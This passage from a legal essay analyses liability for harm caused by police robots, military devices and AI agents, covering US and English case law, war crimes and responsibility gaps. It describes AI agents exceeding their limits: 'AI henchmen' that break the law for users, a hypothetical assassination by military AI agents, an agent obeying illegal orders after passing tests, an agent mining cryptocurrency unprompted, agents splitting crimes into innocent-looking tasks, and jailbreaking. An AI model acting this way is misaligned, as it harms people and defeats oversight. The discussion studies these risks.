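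If a hacker used a police robot to injure a visitor, the visitor would have little chance of winning a suit under section 1983, even if the police had never changed the robot's factory password. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require officials to protect people from private violence. Some federal courts make an exception when officials created the danger, but they usually require more than carelessness. The visitor would have a better chance suing the city for negligence under state law, if the state has given up enough of its immunity. Many states have done so only in part, and some limit the damages.

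### Prosecuting an officer

State prosecutors can charge an officer with assault or robbery, just as they can charge anyone else. Section 242 of title 18 of the US Code, the criminal counterpart of section 1983, also makes it a federal crime to wilfully deprive someone of a constitutional right under colour of law. The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison. It rises to ten years if the victim is injured or the offender uses a dangerous weapon, and to life imprisonment or death if the victim dies.

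The word "wilfully" makes the offence much harder to prove than a civil claim. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), a Georgia sheriff and two other men beat a handcuffed Black prisoner to death. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove an intent to deprive the prisoner of a specific constitutional right. An offender who acts in reckless disregard of a right that the law has made definite meets this test, even without thinking about the Constitution.

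An officer who orders a robot to break a visitor's arm, knowing the visitor is harmless, could be guilty under section 242. The offence does not cover an officer who misreads the camera image or presses the wrong button, even if a civil jury would find the force unreasonable.

### Federal officers

Section 1983 does not normally apply to federal officers, and the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue them personally for constitutional violations. A person injured by an FBI robot would usually have to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act makes the government liable for wrongs that an "employee of the government" commits within the scope of employment, if a private person would be liable for the same wrongs under the law of the state where they happened.

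Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the victim has to identify a human who did something wrong, because a robot is not an employee. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the Act does not allow claims based on strict liability. An officer who uses the robot for a private robbery would probably be acting outside the scope of employment, in which case the government would owe nothing.

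Democracy Forward's *Responding to the Government's Common Arguments in FTCA Litigation* (2025), a guide for claimants' lawyers, describes other limits. The government is not generally liable for independent contractors unless it supervises their daily work, so its liability could depend on whether an FBI employee or a technology company was operating the robot. The Act also does not cover claims for violating the Constitution as such. An exception for combat is relevant mainly to the armed forces.

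The most important exception is for discretionary functions. It protects decisions that involve a choice and are based on considerations of public policy, even if the choice was bad. Whether to buy patrol robots is such a decision. The exception does not cover a failure to change a robot's password if a mandatory rule required staff to change it, because they had no discretion.

The Act excludes most claims for assault and battery, but Congress added a proviso in 1974 that allows them for the acts of federal law enforcement officers. The Supreme Court considered this proviso in *Martin v. United States* (2025). In 2017 an FBI team broke into the home of Trina Martin, her partner and her seven-year-old son near Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and pointed guns at the adults. The agents had meant to raid another house, but the team leader's GPS device had apparently directed them to the wrong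 address.

The Court held that the proviso removes only the bar on claims for intentional wrongs, so the government can still rely on the exception for discretionary functions. But the government cannot escape liability by arguing that the Constitution makes federal law supreme over the state law on which the claim depends. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider the discretionary-function exception. If an FBI robot broke down a family's door by mistake, the family's claim would therefore depend largely on whether agents had any discretion about how to check the address.

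### English police

English law has no equivalent of qualified immunity. An officer may use reasonable force to make an arrest, but is liable for battery if the force is unreasonable. The Police Act 1996 makes the chief constable liable for wrongs that officers commit in the performance, or purported performance, of their functions. In *Weir v Chief Constable of Merseyside* (2003), an off-duty constable was using a police van to help his girlfriend move house when he assaulted a young man and locked him in it. The chief constable was liable because the constable had apparently been acting as a police officer. The same argument could help the victim of the robbery with the police robot. Police can also be liable for carelessness. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), officers arresting a suspected drug dealer knocked over an elderly passer-by, and the Supreme Court held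 them to an ordinary duty of care. Someone hit by a badly steered police robot could therefore sue in negligence without proving a seizure. Claims that the police failed to prevent a stranger's crime are harder to make, but the victim of a hijacked robot could argue that the police had created the danger.

### The Dallas killing

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson killed five police officers at the end of a protest in Dallas, and police cornered him in a college building. According to Police1's *Timeline*, a negotiator talked to him for about four hours, and the two sides exchanged more than 200 shots. Johnson falsely claimed to have planted explosives around the city centre. Commanders considered waiting, approaching from above and using specialised weapons, but judged all three too dangerous.

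The police chief, David Brown, then authorised officers to attach about a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot. An officer drove it down a hallway by remote control, and the explosion killed Johnson. This was the first known case of American police deliberately killing someone with a robot.

The robot made no decisions, so the legal question concerned the officers' use of deadly force. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury declined to charge them, a decision announced in January 2018. News organisations requested records, including transcripts of the negotiations, but did not get them while the investigation was open.

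A grand jury's decision sets no precedent, and no court appears to have ruled on the killing. A judge would probably have found the force reasonable, since Johnson had already killed five people, was still armed and said he had bombs. His family could have argued that he was trapped, and that officers could have pulled back and waited. A police spokesperson told the Dallas Observer that Texas law still allows the department to use a robot in this way (*7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas*, 2023).

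### When no officer is in danger

Joh (2016) argues in *Policing Police Robots* that the law on police use of force is hard to apply to robots. Judges forgive some mistakes because officers must decide quickly under stress, and often accept deadly force because an officer feared for their life. A remote operator has less reason to be afraid. If a suspect shoots at a robot with nobody near it, the bullets threaten only property. Isaacs and colleagues agree that such a threat hardly justifies using force against the suspect.

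Police who send a robot are in less danger than police who go in themselves, so they can justify less force. Courts could reach this result without a new rule, because they must already consider the danger to the officer. But the argument does not apply when somebody else is in danger, since a gunman in a crowd is just as dangerous to the crowd if the police are a mile away. Preis also notes that police do not have to choose the least forceful option, as long as the one they choose is reasonable. Stanley warns that remote operators may misjudge what is happening because they cannot see and hear as much as an officer in the room.

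It is harder to predict whether robots will reduce the force police actually use. Reason (2020) points out that police may use force more often if it becomes safer for them, but may also have less need to escalate.

A recent case in California supports the more hopeful view. On 18 June 2026, Sacramento County sheriff's deputies surrounded a house where Austin Carter, a wanted parolee, had stopped responding to negotiators. DroneXL reports that someone had seen him with a gun earlier. A small drone found him lying still in a garage, with a knife in one hand and the other hidden under his body. The pilot attached a magnet to the drone and used it to pull the knife away. A robot dog cleared debris, a police dog helped with the arrest, and nobody fired a shot. If deputies had walked up to Carter and he had raised the knife, they might have shot him.

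Carter would struggle to show that this was excessive force. According to DroneXL, the sheriff's office did not explain whether the pilot was improvising or following a policy. If there was no policy and another pilot cuts somebody's hand doing the same thing, the county could be harder to hold liable, because the victim would have to prove deliberate indifference rather than rely on a policy.

*What Happens When Police Robots Violate the Constitution?* (Sankar, 2020) proposes making it easier for claimants to overcome qualified immunity when a robot has used force, except in emergencies. The main proposal makes sense if immunity is meant to give officers room for quick decisions under threat. But the exception could cover most of the important cases, because police are most likely to send an armed robot in an emergency. After a killing like the one in Dallas, the two sides would argue about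 whether there was still an emergency after hours of negotiation.

Isaacs and colleagues would make police more liable when they leave more of the decision to a robot, to discourage them from automating difficult judgments. They would also require operators to get a supervisor's approval before firing a robot's weapon. For victims who cannot win in court, they propose a compensation fund modelled on the federal scheme for vaccine injuries and paid for by manufacturers and police departments. Qualified immunity would not apply to claims against the fund. The fund could also help a visitor injured by a police robot's faulty sensor, who would gain nothing from Sankar's reform because there was no seizure.

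## Devices used by armed forces and their contractors

Soldiers can lawfully use devices in ways that police officers cannot. In a war between two states, for example, a soldier may use a drone to kill enemy troops who are asleep in their barracks and pose no immediate threat. If a military device harms civilians or the army's own soldiers, several rules protect the US government from having to pay. The companies that build and operate such devices have less protection, especially since a Supreme Court decision in April 2026.

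### What soldiers may lawfully do

Members of a state's armed forces have a right to fight in a war against another state, and an enemy that captures them cannot prosecute them for lawful acts of war. This protection, called combatant immunity, belongs to the soldier, so a pilot who destroys an enemy tank has it whether she guides the missile herself or lets software choose the tank.

Combatant immunity does not cover war crimes. Attackers must aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful, but a soldier who deliberately sends a drone into a hospital full of patients can be tried in the enemy's courts, in courts at home, or sometimes in an international court.

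Rebels in a civil war do not have this immunity, so their government can prosecute them for murder even if they attack only soldiers. Civilian contractors normally lack it too. An enemy state could put a company's engineer on trial for firing a drone's weapons, even if a soldier could lawfully have done the same.

### Why the US government rarely pays

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow claims against the government that arise from the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime or that arise in a foreign country. Its exception for discretionary functions can also protect the government from liability for decisions made outside combat, such as choosing between two drone designs.

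In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried a computerised air-defence system called Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the combat exception barred claims by victims' families against the government, although Congress had never declared war. The court also rejected the families' claims against the companies that made Aegis. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

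American soldiers usually cannot sue the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries incident to a soldier's service. One claimant had alleged that an army surgeon left a towel in his abdomen. The Act contains no exception for all injuries incident to service, and Justice Clarence Thomas, among others, has urged the Court to reconsider the decision.

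Suppose the robot in example A patrols an army base in Texas and breaks the arms of a civilian visitor and a soldier on duty because a technician ignored a fault. The visitor could probably sue the government for the technician's carelessness, but the soldier could not and would have to rely on military medical care and disability benefits.

English law gives soldiers more scope to sue. *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) arose partly from an incident in Iraq in which one British tank fired on another. The claimants said the ministry should have provided equipment for recognising friendly vehicles. The UK Supreme Court let the negligence claims continue by four votes to three, because it interpreted combat immunity narrowly and did not extend it to decisions about equipment and training made before combat. A soldier whose own side's targeting software misidentified her tank could make a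 similar argument.

### *Hencely v. Fluor*

Because victims usually cannot sue the government, they often sue its contractors. The leading decision is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative wearing a suicide vest, walked towards a race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb, which killed five people, wounded 17 and left Hencely permanently disabled.

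Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services on the base. The army wanted its contractors to hire Afghans, and had approved Nayeb although it knew he had been involved with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to keep him in constant view whenever he was away from his work site. According to the army's investigation, Fluor's lax supervision let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. Fluor also relied on a sign-out system instead of escorting him off the base after his shift. On the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour.

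Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts rejected his claim, reasoning that federal law displaces state-law claims against a contractor involved in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed its instructions.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the claim, and that the combat exception does not itself apply to suits against contractors. A contractor ordinarily has a defence only if the government ordered or authorised the very conduct the claimant complains about. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), for example, a contractor building dikes for the government washed away part of some landowners' property, and was not liable because it had done what the government wanted. The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor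 to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He would have barred the claim because the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone. He predicted that Fluor would blame the army for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might have to judge a wartime decision. He added that lawyers might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, and that the court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016. He also feared that contractors would weigh a commander's needs against the risk of a jury verdict against them years later.

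The majority's rule largely addresses that last worry, because a contractor that follows orders keeps its defence. But Alito is probably right that a trial about disobedience can turn into a trial about the orders themselves. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was liable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the decision overrides similar rules in other federal appeals courts, though Congress could restore contractors' protection by statute.

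A contractor's liability for harm caused by its device depends partly on what the military ordered. If a company flies supply drones for the army, and a drone hits a house after an officer orders a low flight over a village, the company can argue that the army chose the route. It can't use that defence if the drone fell because the company skipped battery checks required by its contract.

### Buying an AI targeting system

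Manufacturers can also rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaces a claim about the design of military equipment if:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
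- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Suppose a company sells the army an AI system that picks out enemy vehicles for an armed drone. The contract requires only that the system identify vehicles correctly at least 95% of the time in an agreed test. The company trains the system mostly on pictures of deserts. In a snowy country, the system mistakes an American lorry for an enemy one, and the drone kills the driver. *Feres* prevents his family from suing the government, so they sue the company over the design.

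The company would probably fail the first part of the test, because the army specified a result and left the choice of training pictures to the company. *Boyle* gives the example of a government order that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, and says that state law could still require a safety feature. The company would have a better argument if army engineers had examined the training data and approved it. A federal appeals court held in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) that a rubber stamp is not enough. Even a careful review may not count as approval of everything the system learned from the data, because the engineers could not have known what it would learn.

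The second part is easier to meet. If the system scored 96% in the agreed test, it conformed to the contract even though it killed the driver, because the contract allowed up to five errors in every hundred identifications. It would not conform if the contract also required 95% accuracy in snow and the system achieved only 70%. Later updates could also make it stop conforming.

Whether the company meets the third part depends on what it knew. If its own tests had shown poor results in snow, it should have told the army, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably not be enough. A company that never tested the system in snow may have nothing to disclose. That gives companies a reason not to test, but they still have to satisfy the other two parts.

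The company needs all three, so this defence would probably fail. It might then cite *Koohi* and argue that the claim arises from combat. *Hencely* weakens that argument because the army did not choose the training pictures, but a supplier that kept to its contract could try to distinguish itself from Fluor. If the company has to compensate the family, it cannot recover the money from the government, because the Supreme Court ruled out such claims in *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977).

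### *Al Shimari v. CACI*

Claimants can lose even after defeating a contractor's claim to immunity, but three former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in occupied Iraq won their case against CACI, an American company that supplied interrogators there. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026), CACI's interrogators and American soldiers subjected detainees to sexual assault, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions in late 2003. The case began in 2008, and in November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded Suhail Al Shimari, Asa'ad Zuba'e and Salah Al-Ejaili $3 million each in compensation and $11 million each in punitive damages.

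A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against CACI in March 2026. CACI claimed to share the government's immunity but had not argued that the government authorised the specific acts. The Supreme Court used much the same reasoning in *Hencely* a month later.

The men's claims depended on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal courts over certain violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under it for violations of international norms. The Court left open only claims resembling three eighteenth-century wrongs, including piracy. The men argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, but the appeals court disagreed and reversed the verdict on 28 August, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports.

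The men's lawyers report that the dismissal is without prejudice (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026), so it does not by itself rule out a new claim. On 30 November they announced that the men had asked the Supreme Court to reinstate the verdict (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026).

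If the petition fails, foreigners injured by a contractor's drone or AI system will have to rely mainly on ordinary tort law. *Hencely* makes such claims easier, because it rejects the broad rule that blocked state-law claims over Abu Ghraib in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009). The decision probably comes too late for claims about events in 2003.

### War crimes when software selects the target

*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) considers when individuals would be guilty of war crimes committed with AI. In one example, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing this, and it kills civilians. If corrupting the data counts as an attack, the specialist is as guilty as if he had pulled a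 trigger. Coco regards the AI as an instrument and the specialist as a direct perpetrator, though some scholars would treat the AI as an innocent agent.

A harder example is a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. The general did not want to kill children, so his guilt depends on the mental state the law requires. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which means that he must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, and under that rule the general could well be guilty.

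A prosecutor might try to meet the stricter test by combining the risk of error across many strikes. If the weapon misidentifies one target in 20 and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 200 strikes is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A general who orders all 200 can therefore be practically certain that at least one will hit the wrong target. But commanders can also predict errors in any long campaign with ordinary artillery, and the laws of war do not make every such campaign a crime. The argument would be stronger if the weapon made far more mistakes than the alternatives and the general knew it.

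States have been reluctant to prosecute mistakes. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because its investigation found that they did not know the building was a hospital.

People who help with a war crime can also be guilty. Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a biased surveillance system, which the government later uses to round up members of a minority. The officer knew that this might happen but did not want it. The International Criminal Court's statute requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, while other international courts have accepted knowledge as enough, so the result could depend on which court hears the case. There must also be a crime to assist, so Coco concludes that if an autonomous weapon kills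 civilians and no human has a guilty mind, nobody can be guilty of assisting.

Command responsibility is also difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. A commander is guilty if he knew or had reason to know that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Some scholars would extend this rule to autonomous weapons, but Coco objects that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The rule does apply to a colonel who learns that his operators are using targeting software to attack civilians and does nothing. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known of the crimes, so judges would have to decide how well a colonel ought to understand the software.

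Coco suggests that lawmakers consider lowering the mental element required for some of these crimes. If negligence were enough, courts could convict officers who deployed a badly tested weapon. But they would also be labelling people who had tried to obey the law as war criminals, which is a good reason to seek compensation by other means.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The conduct of its armed forces counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. In 1914 Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico, and shot him after he failed to pay. An international commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their military position and the means that came with it. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda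 responsible for looting by its soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not they had disobeyed orders. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for its violations there.

The same rule should apply when soldiers deploy an autonomous weapon, but the state must still have broken an international obligation. If the soldiers took every feasible precaution and the weapon still misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, there may be no violation. Victims also usually need their own government to bring the claim, because states are generally immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in war.

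Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should have to pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A later article by Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. The state chooses the weapon and decides where to use it, while civilians can do little to protect themselves.

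The main obstacle is that states would have to consent, and those that use the most drones have the least reason to do so. The 2016 version might also discourage an army from using an autonomous weapon that kills fewer civilians than artillery, because only the autonomous weapon would expose the army to strict liability. The later version avoids this problem but would cost states much more.

Another objection is that rich states might come to treat civilian deaths as an ordinary expense. This seems less serious, because many victims now receive nothing or a small voluntary payment, and a state could pay compensation and still prosecute war criminals.

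### Devices that are military in name only

A sergeant who uses an army drone to rob a jeweller has no combatant immunity, because the robbery is not an act of war. A court-martial could convict him. The United States would probably owe the victim nothing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, as with a federal officer's private robbery. But if he robbed a foreign jeweller abroad, the United States could be responsible to the jeweller's government under the rule in Caire's case.

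Combatant immunity also does not apply when a government uses military devices against its own citizens in peacetime. Soldiers must then justify their use of force under domestic law. In the US, the Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it, as Congress has done for insurrections. Even a lawful deployment would not entitle troops to kill peaceful protesters. A widespread or systematic attack on civilians can also be a crime against humanity, even in peacetime.

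A person who uses armed drones to seize power could be guilty of rebellion or seditious conspiracy in the US, and of treason in England. These laws are of little use if the attempt succeeds, because the new rulers will control the prosecutors. An American president might be immune. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that this could cover an order to the navy's special forces to assassinate a political rival, though other lawyers dispute that reading. The decision does not give the same immunity to anyone who carries out the order.

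### Unlawful orders and the people who refuse them

Superior orders are only a limited defence for soldiers. Under American military law, the defence fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The International Criminal Court's statute likewise rules out the defence if an order was manifestly unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley claimed he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. After German reunification, courts convicted East German guards who had shot people trying to cross the border.

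A soldier who receives such an order therefore has a personal reason to refuse it, but an AI system does not have to fear prison. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns about "AI henchmen", AI agents that serve their users loyally and break the law when that would help. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the other candidate. Human soldiers might refuse, or testify against the president later. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that would-be dictators have so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, many of whom might refuse.

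Victims may also lose a civil claim. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under section 1983. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the system because it is not a person, and the state may be immune. They conclude that the prisoner would have no remedy, which is probably too strong. An official who put the system in charge knowing that it withheld medicine could still be liable, though that would be much harder to prove than a warden's forgery.

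### AI systems built to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes roles should refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. The law would impose duties on the agents without giving them rights, so they would not become legal persons. Anyone deploying them in such a role would first have to show that the agents follow the law. The duties would come mainly from basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and the agents might be free to take some legal risks. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is feasible because current AI models can already read and reason about laws, so programmers do not have to translate every rule into code.

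Many details remain open. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars and reports no consensus among them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the idea of giving AI systems legal duties without legal personhood, and whether engineers could make it work.

An AI agent might refuse illegal orders during a test but obey them later, or somebody who controls the agent might retrain it to obey. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee lawful behaviour. Human soldiers are unreliable too, but each decides separately whether to obey. If thousands of AI agents are copies of one model, a single flaw could make them all obey an illegal order.

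It is also difficult to decide how certain an agent should be before it refuses. Military lawyers can disagree about whether the expected civilian harm from an attack is excessive. An agent that refused every doubtful order could get its own side's soldiers killed. One solution would be to borrow the standard for human soldiers and have the agent refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. That would stop the assassination in the 2032 scenario, but not an attack whose illegality depended on facts the commander had hidden from the agent.

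Another objection is that the law may be unjust. A ruler who controls the legislature can legalise persecution before ordering it. An agent that only follows the law would carry out the order, while a human might refuse on moral grounds. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that in a democracy, laws are a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by other means. That is a good argument while the democracy lasts, but requiring AI to follow the law would do less to stop a ruler who changes the law first than one who has to break it.

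## The dispute over where responsibility should fall

An autonomous device can cause harm that nobody intended and no reasonable precaution would have prevented. There may then be nobody to prosecute or sue. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about how often it occurs and whether the law should close it.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, introduced the term in 2004. As Krook summarises it, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee or control what a machine does once it acts for itself. The argument runs as follows:

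1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could control what caused it and foresee the result.
2. Nobody can fully control or foresee what an autonomous machine does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought society would have to either ban such machines or accept the gap. But "responsible" can mean deserving blame, deserving punishment or having to pay compensation, and the argument is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

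The first premise is roughly true of punishment for serious crimes, because the prosecution must usually prove a guilty mind, but it is false of compensation. An employer pays for harm done by a careless employee it could not have stopped, and a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a cracked sensor its inspectors could not have detected. If nobody has to pay for a robot's mistake, that is because legislators and judges have not made anyone liable.

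Blame is less clear. People blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel and crashes, even though she had no control at the time, because she kept driving when she was tired. Someone who gives an AI agent a bank login and goes to bed has also chosen to give up control. A defender of the premise can reply that this person deserves blame for carelessness, but hardly for stealing $50,000.

The second premise is right that developers often fail to predict what their systems will do. Krook cites an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being prompted to. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its details. A fireworks company, for example, knows that some rockets will misfire but not which ones. Developers also have a good deal of control before anything goes wrong, because they decide which tools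 the agent can use, how closely staff watch it and whether to release it.

The premise still holds in some cases, such as when a failure is of a kind nobody has seen before, or when several companies' agents are safe separately but dangerous together. In a large company, the relevant knowledge may also be scattered among so many employees that no single person could have foreseen the harm. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

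Few people dispute the third premise for today's AI systems. But even if the conclusion follows, it is not always a reason to change the law. Most people accept that nobody is responsible for a lightning strike, but they find it harder to accept that nobody is responsible when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He warned that they might pick a scapegoat.

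When nobody deserves blame for a harm, punishing nobody may be better than convicting the nearest human. Leaving the victim without compensation is harder to defend, because a broken arm is just as bad for the victim whether or not somebody deserves blame for it.

### When an AI agent hires people

Krook makes the most detailed attempt to find such gaps in criminal law, by examining AI agents that hire human workers. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks. Some users call it a scam, and the tasks can be trivial. One listing from February 2026 asked for someone to meet a man called David outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

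An agent could also divide a crime into tasks that look innocent. In one of Krook's examples, a user wants to carry out a terrorist attack, and the agent hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place and buy tickets for it. Each task is legal, and a person who did only one would not know about the plan.

If a user plans an attack and workers unknowingly carry it out, the rule on innocent agents makes the user guilty of whatever the workers do. The rule does not cover a crime that the AI agent came up with itself, because the workers are innocent, the software cannot be guilty, and no human above them had a guilty mind.

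Workers who know what is going on may be liable as accomplices. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), an English court held that an accomplice must at least know the essential facts of the crime. A worker who gives a user firearms training after the agent has explained that the user wants to rob a bank would meet that test if the robbery went ahead. Krook thinks courts may develop a duty for workers to check suspicious tasks, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money. That would be reasonable for large transfers, but a courier paid a few pounds to deliver a backpack has no practical way to investigate.

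### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook considers five scenarios:

- In the first, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". It sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise meetings.
- In the second, a user orders a bank robbery, and the agent hires people to rent a van and teach the user to pick locks.
- In the third, the user hides their identity, so nobody knows who gave the order or what they intended.
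- In the fourth, several users give instructions and nobody is in charge.
- In the fifth, AI agents recruit further agents, which hire the workers. Like the cells of a terrorist group, each branch may know nothing about the others.

For each scenario, Krook asks whether four actors would be criminally liable:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts by itself | No | No | No | If they knew |
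| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly | If they knew |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Several AI agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Krook counts liability as certain in one of the twenty combinations, conditional in ten and absent in nine. These totals match the table if "very unlikely" counts as absent and "unlikely" as conditional.

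Krook concludes that criminal law needs reform, but in every scenario at least one human could still be guilty. Five of the nine "no" answers on guilt concern the AI agent, which cannot be guilty in any scenario, so they do not show that a crime would have no culprit.

The "no" for the unknown user is also misleading. A masked bank robber is guilty even if the police never identify him. Hidden identities make the law harder to enforce, as they did long before AI.

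The clearest gap is in the first scenario, when the workers know nothing. The last scenario has the same gap if the user meant no harm, though Krook assumes that the user was never dishonest, so a user who discovers the pyramid scheme and keeps the profits would not fit the table. The table also leaves out all civil claims and companies that deploy AI agents. It does not show how often each scenario would occur, so it is more useful as a list of hard cases than as a measure of how much crime would go unpunished.

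### Leaving it to the courts

Any remedy should discourage avoidable harm, compensate victims, treat defendants fairly and place the cost on someone who can pay. The simplest option is to rely on existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. He also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices.

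Relying on existing law is fair to defendants, who mostly pay only if they were careless or sold something defective. California bars them from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and the UK legal statement found no need for a special regime. But a victim gets nothing if everyone was careful, or if the victim can't afford the experts needed to prove otherwise. Courts also develop the law slowly when defendants settle the important cases, as Character.AI and Google did.

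### Strict liability for developers or users

Ohm also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, because he did not want to rely on the courts alone. Strict liability would compensate more people and give developers a reason to look for precautions that a court might never think of.

The main objection is that developers would pay for harm they could not prevent. Krook accepts that users can still "jailbreak" AI models, or bypass their safeguards, despite more than twenty years of research into such attacks. A developer could argue that it should not have to pay for the harm every time a criminal succeeds. Supporters of developer liability could reply that a large developer can include the cost in its prices, while a victim cannot. That reply is weaker for a developer who gives software away.

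Krook proposes strict liability crimes for developers whose systems cause large-scale harm to society, by analogy with manufacturers that let chemicals into waterways. Fines might be justified, but prison sentences would not make people who are already careful take more care. Krook also suggests making it a crime to deliberately bypass an AI model's safeguards, but concedes that this could burden users who bypass them for research.

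Users differ in how well they can prevent harm and pay for it. A warehouse company that runs fifty robots can train its staff, limit the robots' speed and buy insurance. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI agent can do little to check how it works and may have no savings. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, a rule that fits the warehouse company much better than the subscriber.

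### When the loss is larger than the defendant's assets

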